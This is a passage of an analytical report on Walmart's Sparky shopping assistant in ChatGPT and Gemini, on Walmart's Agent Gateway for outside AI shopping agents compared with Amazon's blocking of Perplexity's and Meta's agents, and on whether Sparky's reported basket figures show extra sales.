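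Sephora built its app around its loyalty programme and personal recommendations, which are also among Walmart's reasons for using Sparky. Instacart's technology chief, Anirban Kundu, said the company wanted to take people "from inspiration to a full cart", according to PYMNTS. Like Walmart, Instacart sells groceries, so a checkout limited to one item at a time would have been of little use to it.

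Most of these explanations come from companies promoting a new service with a partner, so none includes much about money. A retailer that disliked OpenAI's commission would have had little reason to mention it at a joint launch.

Walmart is part of Universal Cart, Google's own shopping cart, so it may not have rejected native checkout altogether. Modern Retail reported that each retailer chooses whether shoppers pay inside the cart, on its own website or either. Neither Google nor Walmart has said which Walmart chose. If Walmart accepts Google Pay inside the cart, it returned to native checkout about seven months after abandoning it in ChatGPT. That would be consistent with Danker's main complaint, which was about ordering one item at a time, but it would weaken his argument that Walmart needs Sparky to complete the sale.

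### OpenAI's partnership with Amazon

OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026, five days before it began removing Instant Checkout. The deal included a $50 billion investment from Amazon, making Walmart's biggest online rival a major investor in the company that decides which shops ChatGPT recommends.

Forrester suggested that Amazon wanted help competing with Google. In Forrester's February survey, 71% of American adults who use the internet had searched for products on Google in the past month, compared with 54% on Amazon. A few years earlier, shoppers had been more likely to start on Amazon. ChatGPT had become the third most used tool for product searches in both the United States and Britain.

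Forrester then speculated that the partners might bring back Instant Checkout as an Amazon "Buy" button or share data on what people look for and buy. Either would hurt Walmart. Many shoppers would find an Amazon button beside a protein supplement quicker than opening Sparky and logging in, and Amazon could use the shared data to learn what shoppers wanted before they had chosen a shop.

Forrester presented these ideas as speculation, and no sign of either had appeared by early December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that in November Amazon was still blocking purchases by outside AI agents. For the time being, Walmart was therefore more open to ChatGPT's users than Amazon was, despite Amazon's investment.

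Amazon has not tied itself to OpenAI either. In April it joined the council that oversees UCP, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe. Rijo lists ten members, including Target and Etsy but not Walmart, which helped develop UCP. Amazon, Walmart's main rival, may therefore have more formal influence over Google's standard than Walmart does.

Amazon gains from its investment in OpenAI if people trust ChatGPT, so it has a reason not to press for obvious favouritism. The greater risk for Walmart is a slight bias towards Amazon among similar offers, which would be hard to detect. In the autumn, OpenAI dropped its assurance that partnerships did not influence product results. That assurance would have covered Amazon, but there is no evidence that OpenAI dropped it because of the partnership.

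### Google's cart reaches Gemini

Google had promised Universal Cart for the summer, but it launched in the United States on 15 October. *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) announced it for Search and Gemini. According to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026), the cart alerts shoppers when a price falls or an item is back in stock, and suggests which saved card to use.

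These functions overlap with Sparky's. If the GLP-1 shopper finds her protein powder in Gemini, she can save it in Google's cart and wait for a lower price, while Sparky would try to help her finish the order at Walmart. Google's cart can also warn shoppers that two products don't work together, so someone buying a television and a cable might get useful advice from Google before Sparky can give it.

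Ganapathy told Modern Retail that shoppers can add a retailer's products without any action by the retailer, so Walmart could not keep its products out by doing nothing. Ganapathy said retailers have to connect through UCP only if they want a smoother checkout.

Google's cart is less useful to shoppers who have already started a Walmart order. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) describes the transfer to a shop's website as one-way, which suggests that items already in a shopper's Walmart cart would not appear in Google's. Matt Maher of the research firm M7 Innovations doubted that people would return to Google's cart regularly, and told Modern Retail that only Amazon, and perhaps Walmart and Target, see that behaviour.

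But Google may learn more about purchases that people don't complete. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) notes that the cart changes where this data is stored and how advertisers follow up with shoppers who abandon items. Walmart can remind a shopper about a cart she abandons on its website, but Google has the record if she leaves the items in Google's cart.

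### OpenAI returns to payments

OpenAI's next attempt was a partnership with Visa, announced in June 2026, that would let AI agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. In principle, the agents could buy from any of the more than 175 million places that accept Visa, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. But the companies had no product or launch date, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that they did not yet know what the service would look like for users.

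OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Shoppers add a card once. Before each purchase, they check the items and total, then approve the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the order, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not taking a cut at launch.

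The wallet differs from Instant Checkout mainly in the work it requires of merchants. OpenAI had to connect each merchant to Instant Checkout, while an agent with the wallet can pay through a merchant's existing checkout. The merchant still has to give the agent access and make sure its fraud checks don't flag the order as fraudulent. OpenAI published guidance on both.

The wallet could also let shoppers bypass Sparky. If Walmart accepted an agent using the wallet on its website, a ChatGPT user could order protein powder without opening Sparky's window. Few people had the wallet at launch, but OpenAI expects users to eventually set spending limits and leave whole purchases to their agents.

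Three days before the wallet, OpenAI introduced company profiles and "Business Agents", which answer questions about a company's products inside ChatGPT. Businesses can update their own catalogues, prices and availability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). OpenAI first offered the agents to eligible online shops and services in the United States. They could give smaller retailers some of what Walmart gets from Sparky, without the cost of developing an assistant.

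### Have the platforms limited retailers' assistants?

No public rule or reported incident shows OpenAI or Google restricting Sparky or another retailer's assistant. OpenAI took Instant Checkout into account in its rankings in 2025 but no longer lists it as a factor, so the rankings may now be fairer to retailers that use their own checkout.

Google has opened its own AI agent, Gemini Spark, to some outside services. It began adding Instacart on 1 July, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). The updates for 1 and 7 July list five outside apps, none of them Walmart's. That may only mean Walmart was using UCP instead.

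In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million, part of a total penalty of €890 million, for giving its own services, including shopping results, better placement in search results. Constantin links this to Google leaving the European Union out of its plans for Universal Cart. The case did not concern Gemini or Sparky, but it is a reason to watch where Google places its cart relative to retailers' own services.

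Walmart would depend less on either company if it offered Sparky in more chatbots. Danker said in March that Sparky would go to "anybody else that we ever integrate with", Mishra reported. Neither Walmart nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed the talks about Claude that Albu reported, and no launch in Claude was publicly known by early December.

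## How does Walmart treat outside shopping agents, and how does Amazon?

Sparky can appear only in chatbots whose owners agree to host it. A customer can also send her own AI agent to Walmart's website, even if the agent's maker has no deal with Walmart. Suppose the shopper with the GLP-1 prescription tells an agent to buy another tub of protein powder. The agent opens the website in a browser, signs in with her password, chooses a tub and pays.

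Walmart gets the sale, but the agent looks at the products instead of the shopper. Sparky can't suggest a shaker bottle to her, and no person sees the position a brand paid for. Walmart may not know that software placed the order. It loses much the same control as it did under Instant Checkout, but here it has no partner to renegotiate with.

In autumn 2026, Walmart said it would admit agents that followed its rules. Amazon blocked a popular new one.

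### What Walmart announced in October

On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced a separate way for agents to access its store, a way for customers to supervise them, and a set of terms. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Walmart wanted to solve two problems. When an agent signs in as the customer, its orders are mixed with the customer's own, so a household can't tell who bought what. Agents that use the website are also slow and sometimes get stuck, because its pages are designed for people.

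The **Walmart Agent Gateway** is a new way for outside agents to shop at Walmart. According to Sunil (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, agents connect to it through MCP, the open standard behind ChatGPT's apps. An agent can search for products and place an order by exchanging messages with Walmart's systems instead of clicking through web pages. A Reuters report on KSL, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's agent Muse as examples of assistants the Gateway is meant for.

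Walmart limits what outside shopping agents can learn about a customer. In an example that Sunil quotes, Walmart helps an agent find the sourdough bread a customer usually buys without sharing the rest of her shopping history. This protection weakens with use, because an agent that asks for her usual bread, milk, coffee and detergent will soon know most of what she buys each week.

The first time an agent shops through the Gateway, Walmart creates an **Agent Profile** for it in the customer's account. The customer links the agent to the profile by signing in to Walmart. The agent's orders then appear separately from the customer's own, and the customer can withdraw the agent's access at any time.

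By default, a customer has to approve every purchase, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). She can instead let the agent buy within a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, although Walmart may still ask her to confirm an order below that limit. Walmart did not say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month, Rijo notes. If a $100 limit applies per order, an agent that ordered every day could spend $700 in a week.

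Walmart's terms prohibit agents from changing the customer's payment method or doing anything "beyond what the shopper intends", Sunil reports. Agents cannot see card details, and they get the same prices as people. Walmart can block agents that break the rules.

Walmart can enforce some of these rules through its own software. If the Gateway never sends out a card number, no agent can misuse it. The rule about the shopper's intentions is harder to enforce, because Walmart receives the order but not the conversation that led to it. If a shopper asked for vanilla powder and the agent bought chocolate, Walmart would see an ordinary sale. Customers can use Walmart's returns process after such a mistake, according to EconoTimes. A return doesn't help a shopper who needs the right item immediately, such as an ingredient for that night's dinner.

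### What was running by December

Reports differed on whether the Gateway had launched. Reuters wrote that it had, while *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) described Walmart as still building it. EconoTimes reported that it would start as an invitation-only beta test for companies and developers. Most likely, an early version was available to a few invited companies. No report establishes that ChatGPT, Gemini or Muse had connected to it.

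Walmart promised Agent Profiles "in the next month", or by about 21 November, but no confirmation of their launch had appeared by early December. Every Walmart account holder is supposed to get them, even without a paid Walmart+ membership (KSL's Reuters report). If they were late, ordinary customers could not yet use the Gateway as Walmart had described.

In the October announcement, as quoted by Rijo, Walmart listed "Sparky and conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others" among the ways it already served customers. This is the best evidence that some Walmart service was working in Gemini by then, but Walmart could have meant Google's Universal Cart, which had opened six days earlier, rather than Sparky.

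### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon first tried to block an outside agent through the courts. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can shop on Amazon for users. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers demanded that Perplexity stop this shopping and identify its agents. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of concealing them.

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally "accessed" its computers without permission. On 9 March 2026, a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's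 access, even if the customers had.

Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle its AI rivals. Amazon called Comet's agent "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The judges based their decision on how Comet works:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser.
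2. The agent takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) supported Perplexity on behalf of several organisations, including the browser maker Mozilla. The judges relied on the brief's technical description, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). They concluded that the agent was a tool and that its user was the one accessing Amazon.

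Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had said the agent behaved like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not decide which comparison was better.

The appeals judges also found little evidence that the agent would do Amazon lasting harm. Amazon had argued that the agent might miss the best price or product, but the court considered this concern weak and abstract, and Amazon's security arguments did not convince the judges either (Cooley's summary). The court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the district court's reasoning "a shockingly poor effort", and in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) he wrote that the appeals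 judges seemed to agree.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit went back to the district court, where Amazon could still win. The appeals court had considered only whether Amazon was likely to succeed under the hacking laws, and did not decide claims that an agent breaks a website's terms of service.

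The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents use its site. A retailer that can't sue an agent's maker for hacking can still try to detect and block the agent.

### The block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent ten days later. Meta had released Muse in September 2026, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times in five days (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's shop from Muse, but Meta refused. On 20 September, Amazon told users it had blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon now shows a pop-up stating that Muse is not authorised when the agent tries to shop there.

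Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each request they send to its website. Amazon said Muse didn't do this. Amazon also objected that Muse could open a customer's account pages and purchase history when she asked it to.

Meta runs each user's Muse agent in its own isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. A second agent reviews sensitive actions, such as purchases, and prevents Muse from seeing passwords and card numbers. Deutscher writes that Meta could in theory still read the data in these machines, but was testing a version that would make this impossible.

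Muse's design could also put Meta in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. Comet reaches Amazon through the user's computer, while Muse runs on Meta's servers. Cooley warned that agents that don't connect through the user's computer carry a greater legal risk, because a court might decide that the AI company itself was accessing the shop.

Amazon was also working to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Its investment in OpenAI evidently did not exempt OpenAI's agents.

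Amazon had been adding these limits for more than a year. In 2025, it changed its policies to forbid agents from imitating humans or evading tests that detect bots, EMARKETER reported. By November, it had also blocked the programs that fetch live web pages for ChatGPT and supply ChatGPT's search engine, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Those blocks make Amazon's products harder for ChatGPT to find as well as to buy.

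### Are Amazon's reasons convincing?

Amazon has a good case on identification and account security. If software signs in with a customer's password and behaves like a person, a shop can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief. Walmart plans to give each agent its own profile and keep card details away from it, which supports Amazon's concern. But Walmart's plans also show that a retailer can deal with the problem without excluding agents altogether.

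Amazon's argument about quality is weaker, because a customer who finds her agent slow or careless can stop using it. In late October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called outside agents "still not great, nor more convenient" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). He may well be right about many of them, since Walmart too found that agents get stuck on its website. Amazon also has to handle the return and the complaint when an agent orders the wrong thing.

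Critics suspect Amazon is protecting its advertising. That business brought in about a tenth of the company's revenue last year, and much of it depends on people looking at sponsored products. Amazon also has its own assistants to protect. It says more than 400 million people used Alexa for Shopping within a year, and that shoppers who use its assistant Rufus are 60% more likely to buy. That difference may partly be because people who are ready to buy have more reason to ask for help. EMARKETER argues that keeping Rufus within Amazon's shop protects customer loyalty and data about what people search for, as well as advertising.

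Amazon says it sees no threat to its advertising business from outside agents, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav (*Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов*, 2026).

Two facts suggest that account security does not fully explain Amazon's policy. First, Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but it also wants their makers to "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as quoted by Deutscher, so it could still turn away an agent that identifies itself. Second, the program that supplies ChatGPT's search engine reads web pages without signing in to anyone's account, so blocking it does not protect purchase histories. Amazon could have other legitimate reasons for that block, such as not wanting an AI company to use its product pages for free.

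Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which completes purchases for its customers on other merchants' websites, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Opens Its Platform While Walmart Automates Its Warehouses*. It does allow some outside AI. In September 2026, Amazon began letting merchants use its seller tools through Anthropic's Claude, as Westmoreland (2026) announced in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*. Managing stock through Claude doesn't take shoppers away from Amazon's pages.

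### Why Walmart and Amazon differ

Home Depot's position is close to Walmart's. Its technology chief, Angie Brown, said it would admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they are shopping for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). In October, the company was talking to Meta about how Muse should identify itself and the customer.

| | Walmart | Home Depot | Amazon |
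|---|---|---|---|
| Can outside agents buy? | Yes, if they follow its terms | Yes, if they identify themselves and the customer | Amazon decides; it has blocked Muse |
| Intended route | Agent Gateway, by invitation during the beta | Under discussion with Meta in Muse's case | None announced |
| Customer's controls | Approval of each order, or a spending limit | None reported | None reported |
| Position in late 2026 | Gateway in beta; launch of Agent Profiles unconfirmed | Talks with Meta under way in October | Muse blocked; Perplexity case back in the district court |

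All three want to know who is using their sites. Amazon treats outside agents differently because it has more to lose when a shopper lets an agent choose the store.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want protein powder. Out of habit, 70 go to Amazon and 30 to Walmart. If one in ten from each group instead sends an agent that picks each shop half the time, those ten agents make five purchases at each shop. Amazon's total falls from 70 to 68, and Walmart's rises from 30 to 32.

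If Amazon blocks the agent and all seven customers who use one return to shop without it, Amazon keeps all 70 sales. If they let the agent buy from Walmart instead, Amazon keeps 63. In this example, blocking leaves Amazon better off only if at least six of the seven return, so it has to be confident that nearly all of them would rather keep shopping there than keep using their agents. EMARKETER sees the same risk in limiting shoppers to one shop's assistant while agents that can compare many shops improve.

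Walmart has less reason to take that gamble. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) argued in March that people who decide what to buy on outside AI platforms may see Walmart's products more often than Amazon's. It added that Walmart, unlike Amazon, has no cloud business to consider when it makes deals with those platforms. Digiday's *Walmart says ‘open partnerships’ are central to its AI strategy* describes Walmart's approach as part of a longer history of retailers and technology companies working together to depend less on Amazon.

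Advertising probably matters too, but it can't fully explain why the two companies differ. Walmart also earns much of its profit from ads and membership fees, so it has a lot to lose if agents ignore ads.

The difference between the two companies may not last. On 17 November, Jassy said that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents if they gave customers a good experience, according to a Chinese report, 新浪网's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026). But he had said a year earlier that Amazon was "having conversations" with the makers of such agents, and the company had since blocked more agents.

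Money could be another obstacle. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, says it is still unsettled how money will change hands and whether shoppers want agents at all. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made by agents. Neither Walmart nor the agent companies are known to charge the other a fee for using Walmart's Gateway.

### Does the Gateway open Walmart's shop?

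The Gateway should make it easier for agents to buy from Walmart, but it also gives Walmart more power over them. Walmart can identify each agent that uses the Gateway, see a record of its orders, and cut off its access, whereas an agent in a browser can try to pass as a person.

Walmart also supplies the search results. If an agent asks for protein powder, Walmart's systems decide which products to return and probably in what order. In the mock shop that Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built, a product's position on the page strongly affected whether AI models chose it. The effect may differ when a model reads a list instead of a web page, but Walmart could still influence the choice without showing the customer anything. It has not disclosed whether brands will be able to pay for better placement in these results.

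Like ChatGPT before Sparky opens, the shopper's agent can compare Walmart's offer with Target's and leave Walmart. It also takes over some of what Sparky does inside ChatGPT. Through the Gateway, Walmart can suggest a shaker bottle only to the agent, which may never mention it to the shopper.

In August, the appeals court made it hard to use hacking law against agents like Perplexity's, but it left room for claims based on a website's terms. Eleven weeks later, Walmart published terms written specifically for agents. It has not linked them to the ruling, but they could strengthen its position if it ever sues an agent's maker.

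Walmart's openness will depend on how it treats agents that don't use the Gateway. In October it threatened to block only agents that break its terms, so an agent that follows them should still be able to shop through a browser. If Walmart later requires every agent to use the Gateway, it will be able to decide which companies' agents can buy there, as Amazon already tries to do.

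## Does the arrangement bring Walmart more sales?

People outside the companies can't yet tell whether the arrangement brings Walmart more sales. By early December 2026, Walmart had not published a sales or conversion figure for Sparky inside ChatGPT or Gemini. Its best-known figure, that Sparky users have 40% larger baskets, mainly describes shopping in Walmart's own app. Much of that difference may come from who uses Sparky and what they need to buy.

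### What Walmart's figures measure

Walmart has released most of its Sparky numbers in earnings calls. Axios' *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO* (2026) covered the February call, Dolphin Research's *WMT (Trans): 2.9bn tax rebate to slash prices* (2026) has notes on the August call, and 新浪网 published a Chinese-language report of Furner's remarks of 19 November.

| Earnings call | Figure | What it compares |
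|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Orders about 35% larger | Sparky users with other customers |
| February 2026 | About half of app users | People who have used Sparky at least once, as a share of all app users |
| May 2026 | Weekly users more than doubled | The end of one quarter with its start, or with the quarter before |
| August 2026 | About 40% more spent per order | Sparky users with other customers |
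| August 2026 | About 70% more users | The same quarter a year earlier |
| November 2026 | Baskets 40% larger | Probably Sparky users with other customers, as in August |
| November 2026 | Use in the United States more than doubled | The same quarter a year earlier |

The February figures describe Walmart's own shop, because Sparky was not open to the public in ChatGPT until March. Modern Retail's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* (2026) links the figures to the assistant in Walmart's app. The later figures may include some orders from ChatGPT, but Walmart did not report those separately.

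The 40% figure made headlines in November, although Walmart had already given it in August. Best (2026) wrote in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* that using Sparky "has led to" the increase. The August notes support only the weaker claim that people who use Sparky spend more per order than people who don't.

Half of app users have tried Sparky, but that figure counts someone who opened it once the same as someone who uses it every week. Danker said in March that Sparky sometimes pops up by itself and offers to add a household's regular items (Walmart), so a single tap on such an offer might count too. The technology news site eWeek noted that Walmart has not disclosed how many people use Sparky daily.

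The growth figures don't fit together well. The August figure puts the number of users 70% higher than in summer 2025, when Sparky launched. If the number doubled in early 2026 and didn't fall afterward, it must have been at least 15% lower in January than in the launch summer. Perhaps many people tried Sparky when it was new and then stopped. More likely, Walmart counted weekly users for the May call and something else for the August call.

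### Who opens Sparky?

People with a lot to buy may be more likely to ask an assistant for help. A parent planning a week of dinners might open Sparky, while someone who has run out of milk types "milk" into the search box. The parent's order would be larger even without Sparky.

A large order also gives the customer more chances to use Sparky. Someone buying forty items spends longer in the app than someone buying two, and may see more of Sparky's offers. If Walmart counts every order in which the customer used Sparky at some point, large orders will be more common in that group.

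The type of product also affects the average order value. Danker said phone chargers and tyres are among the top items people find through Sparky (Walmart). A set of four tyres costs far more than a bag of groceries, so a few tyre orders can raise the average considerably.

Sparky's users may also have already been spending more than other customers. Walmart+ members spend about four times as much as non-members, according to Dolphin Research. That figure is for total spending, not the size of each order, but if members use Sparky more than non-members do, the comparison partly reflects membership.

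In the following invented example, every large order is worth $100 and every small one $50, with or without Sparky.

| Invented example | Orders with Sparky | Orders without Sparky |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders, $100 each | 750 | 250 |
| Small orders, $50 each | 250 | 750 |
| Total sales | $87,500 | $62,500 |
| Average order | $87.50 | $62.50 |

The average order with Sparky is exactly 40% larger. But if Walmart removed Sparky, the same people would place the same 2,000 orders and spend the same $150,000.

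Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Sparky can plan a week of high-protein meals and put the ingredients in the cart with one tap (Dolphin Research), and some of those shoppers would otherwise have forgotten an ingredient. The gap also stayed about the same size, or grew slightly, while many more people started using Sparky. If the early users had been Walmart's biggest spenders, the average should have fallen as more typical customers joined. This is modest evidence against the idea that Sparky just attracts bigger spenders, but it doesn't rule out that typical customers save Sparky for their big weekly shop.

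In February, Guggina attributed bigger baskets to better discovery and higher conversion, according to Constellation Research's *Walmart's Sparky AI agent increases order value*. Better discovery could make baskets bigger, but higher conversion normally means that more visitors place an order, which doesn't make each order larger. Guggina may have meant that shoppers accept more of the individual products Sparky suggests.

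### A test that would settle it

Walmart could choose households at random and hide Sparky from a random half of them for three months. The two groups should have about the same mix of members, large families and people who need tyres, so any clear difference in spending would come from Sparky.

Walmart would have to compare everyone in the two groups, including households that could use Sparky but never did, because leaving those out would bring back the selection problem. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that households without access to Sparky spend $600 on average and households with access spend $606. If one in ten households with access used Sparky, the extra $6 per household works out to $60 per household that used it, or about 10% more spending. This assumes that Sparky has no effect on households that don't use it.

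The test should measure total spending, online and in stores, rather than the size of each order. If Sparky leads a customer to combine two $50 orders into one, her average order doubles but Walmart sells nothing extra. Walmart could still benefit, because one delivery costs less than two. eWeek quoted its finance chief, John David Rainey, as saying Sparky was "strengthening our digital unit economics as it scales", and he may have been referring partly to such savings.

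Walmart would need OpenAI's help to test the embedded version. ChatGPT could show the same Walmart product to two random groups, one with Sparky's window and the other with an ordinary link. Walmart would have to count purchases for at least several days afterwards, since a shopper can start an order in ChatGPT and finish it in the Walmart app. This would show whether the window leads to more purchases than a link. To learn whether ChatGPT brings Walmart any extra sales, the companies would need a third group who saw no Walmart products there.

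Walmart may have run tests like these privately. It has not published any.

### Reluctant buyers in the chat, eager buyers on the website

Shoppers who reach Walmart through AI agents are more likely to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (8 December 2026). Many have already decided by the time they arrive. The higher conversion rate seems to contradict the Instant Checkout pilot, in which products sold inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of those with a link.

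The pilot compared two places to pay among people who were already using ChatGPT, while the December report compares shoppers sent to Walmart by AI with other shoppers. The results are consistent, since the products that did better in the pilot were the ones that sent people from ChatGPT to Walmart's website.

Figures from outside Walmart suggest the same. *AI Shopping Traffic Converts 74% Better Than Traditional Browsing* (Scott, 2026) reported the 74% difference for a Thanksgiving when online sales reached a record $7.1 billion. If 3% of ordinary visitors bought something, a rate 74% higher would be about 5.2%. The figure covers online shopping in general, so it can't show how well Sparky works. Thanksgiving is also unusual because many people are looking for a particular discount.

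Microsoft's Copilot figures, which were highest for people who clearly intended to shop, also suggest that the visitors matter more than the technology.

Visitors from AI can also have a high conversion rate but place few orders because there are so few of them. If 2% of a shop's visits come from AI and those visitors are 74% more likely to buy than others, they would place about 3.4% of the orders. Instacart, for example, has received few orders from AI agents.

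A higher conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean more sales. Before chatbots, someone choosing a television might have visited Walmart's website on three different days and bought one on the third, a conversion rate of 33%. If she now does her research in ChatGPT and visits Walmart's website only once, to buy, the rate rises to 100%, but Walmart still sells one television.

### Would Walmart have made these sales anyway?

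Danker cited supplement purchases in ChatGPT as evidence that it brings Walmart extra business, since groceries lead in Walmart's own search. He said Walmart's regular grocery customers have "a Walmart-shaped pipe" into their homes, which could now also carry electronics, beauty products and clothes (Walmart).

The pilot was a poor test of whether the arrangement brings Walmart more sales. Customers had to buy one item at a time, which is impractical for groceries, so the pilot couldn't show what people would do with a better checkout. Sparky's shared cart makes it easier to shop for groceries from ChatGPT, so a larger share of the orders that start there may now be ones Walmart would otherwise have received through its app.

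Even the supplements may not be extra sales. To find out, Walmart would need to know what the buyers would have done without ChatGPT. Danker's GLP-1 shopper, for example, could easily have bought protein powder at Walmart anyway if she collects her prescription there. Walmart fills so many GLP-1 prescriptions that they added about one percentage point to its American sales growth in each of the previous two fiscal years, according to Dolphin Research. Its health customers spend about three times as much as its average customer.

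If she gets her prescription elsewhere and has never shopped at Walmart, the sale is much more likely to be extra. Walmart has said that ChatGPT brings in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, which is the best evidence it has offered. The effect on sales depends on the starting rate. If 10 of every 100 buyers from search engines were new to Walmart, 20 of every 100 from ChatGPT would be, and the other 80 would be existing customers.

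"New" could also mean new to Walmart's website. More than 150 million customers visit Walmart's stores or website each week, according to Associated Press' *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (2026), so some of the ChatGPT shoppers Walmart counts as new have probably been paying cash in its stores for years.

An existing customer can still bring extra sales. She might buy a shaker bottle that Sparky suggests, or buy her protein powder from Walmart instead of Target. Probably only some of the sales through ChatGPT are extra, but there isn't enough information to estimate the share.

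### Do Walmart's total sales show an effect?

Walmart's online sales kept growing quickly after Sparky entered ChatGPT, but the growth rate fell. Its U.S. e-commerce sales rose 28% in the quarter reported in November 2025 (PYMNTS's *Walmart US eCommerce Sales Jump 28% as Consumers Seek Value*). Growth was 26% in the first quarter of the next fiscal year (Quartr's *Walmart (WMT) Oppenheimer 26th Annual Consumer Growth and E-Commerce Conference summary*), 24% in the second (Dolphin Research) and 23% in the third (Associated Press).

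Sparky may still have increased sales. High growth rates are harder to maintain as a business gets larger, and growth might have slowed more without Sparky. The effect would also be hard to see in the totals. Suppose customers use Sparky for 5% of online orders, and it makes each of those orders 40% larger. Walmart's online sales would then be only 2% higher than without it. The increase from ChatGPT alone would presumably be smaller still.

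Other changes at Walmart could easily hide an effect of that size. In the quarter reported in August, fast deliveries in the United States grew 48% and marketplace sales grew 52%, and by the end of July Walmart had cut prices on 11,000 products, compared with its usual 5,000 or so (Dolphin Research).

Comparable sales, which include store and online sales, are even less useful for judging Sparky. Their growth slowed to 2.9% in the quarter reported in November 2026, from 4.5% a year earlier, partly because of a federal law that caps the prices of some expensive drugs (Associated Press).

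Walmart's executives have become more confident about AI's effect on sales. In August 2025, two months after Sparky's launch, McMillon said that AI had not yet affected sales, CX Dive reported. By October 2026, Guggina was crediting AI with marked gains in order value and conversion, Silberstein (2026) reported in *AI is ‘reshaping’ Walmart and Sparky is leading the charge*. But he was talking about automation in stores and deliveries as well as Sparky. Faster delivery could persuade people to order more even if they never opened the assistant.

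### How good is Sparky?

Danker acknowledged to investors in March that Sparky still handled some questions badly. He said his team was studying customers' queries "pretty obsessively" to find those questions, and that Walmart was "still just scratching the surface" on some basic needs (Walmart). Walmart's own assessment is close to EMARKETER's warning that Sparky was not yet fully reliable.

A poor answer could lose Walmart more sales in ChatGPT than in its app. Someone who opens the Walmart app has usually decided to shop there, and may rephrase the question or switch to the search box. The GLP-1 shopper had only asked about her medicine. If Sparky shows her the wrong powder, she can return to the conversation and buy nothing.

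Walmart has since tried to improve Sparky's suggestions. By August, the assistant could recognise a customer's recent online and in-store purchases and avoid suggesting them again (Dolphin Research). PYMNTS's *The Era of Guessing What’s on the Shelf Is Over* (2026) reports that Walmart was also collecting new data from its stores, including how people use the app there and what they ask staff, and from services such as car repair. This data could help Sparky answer questions that depend on what a particular store has on its shelves.

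Walmart has not published Sparky's response times, error rates or the share of its suggestions that customers accept. It would also help to know how many people return after their first try. Weekly use has grown, which suggests that many people find Sparky helpful, but the total can grow even if many try it once and leave.
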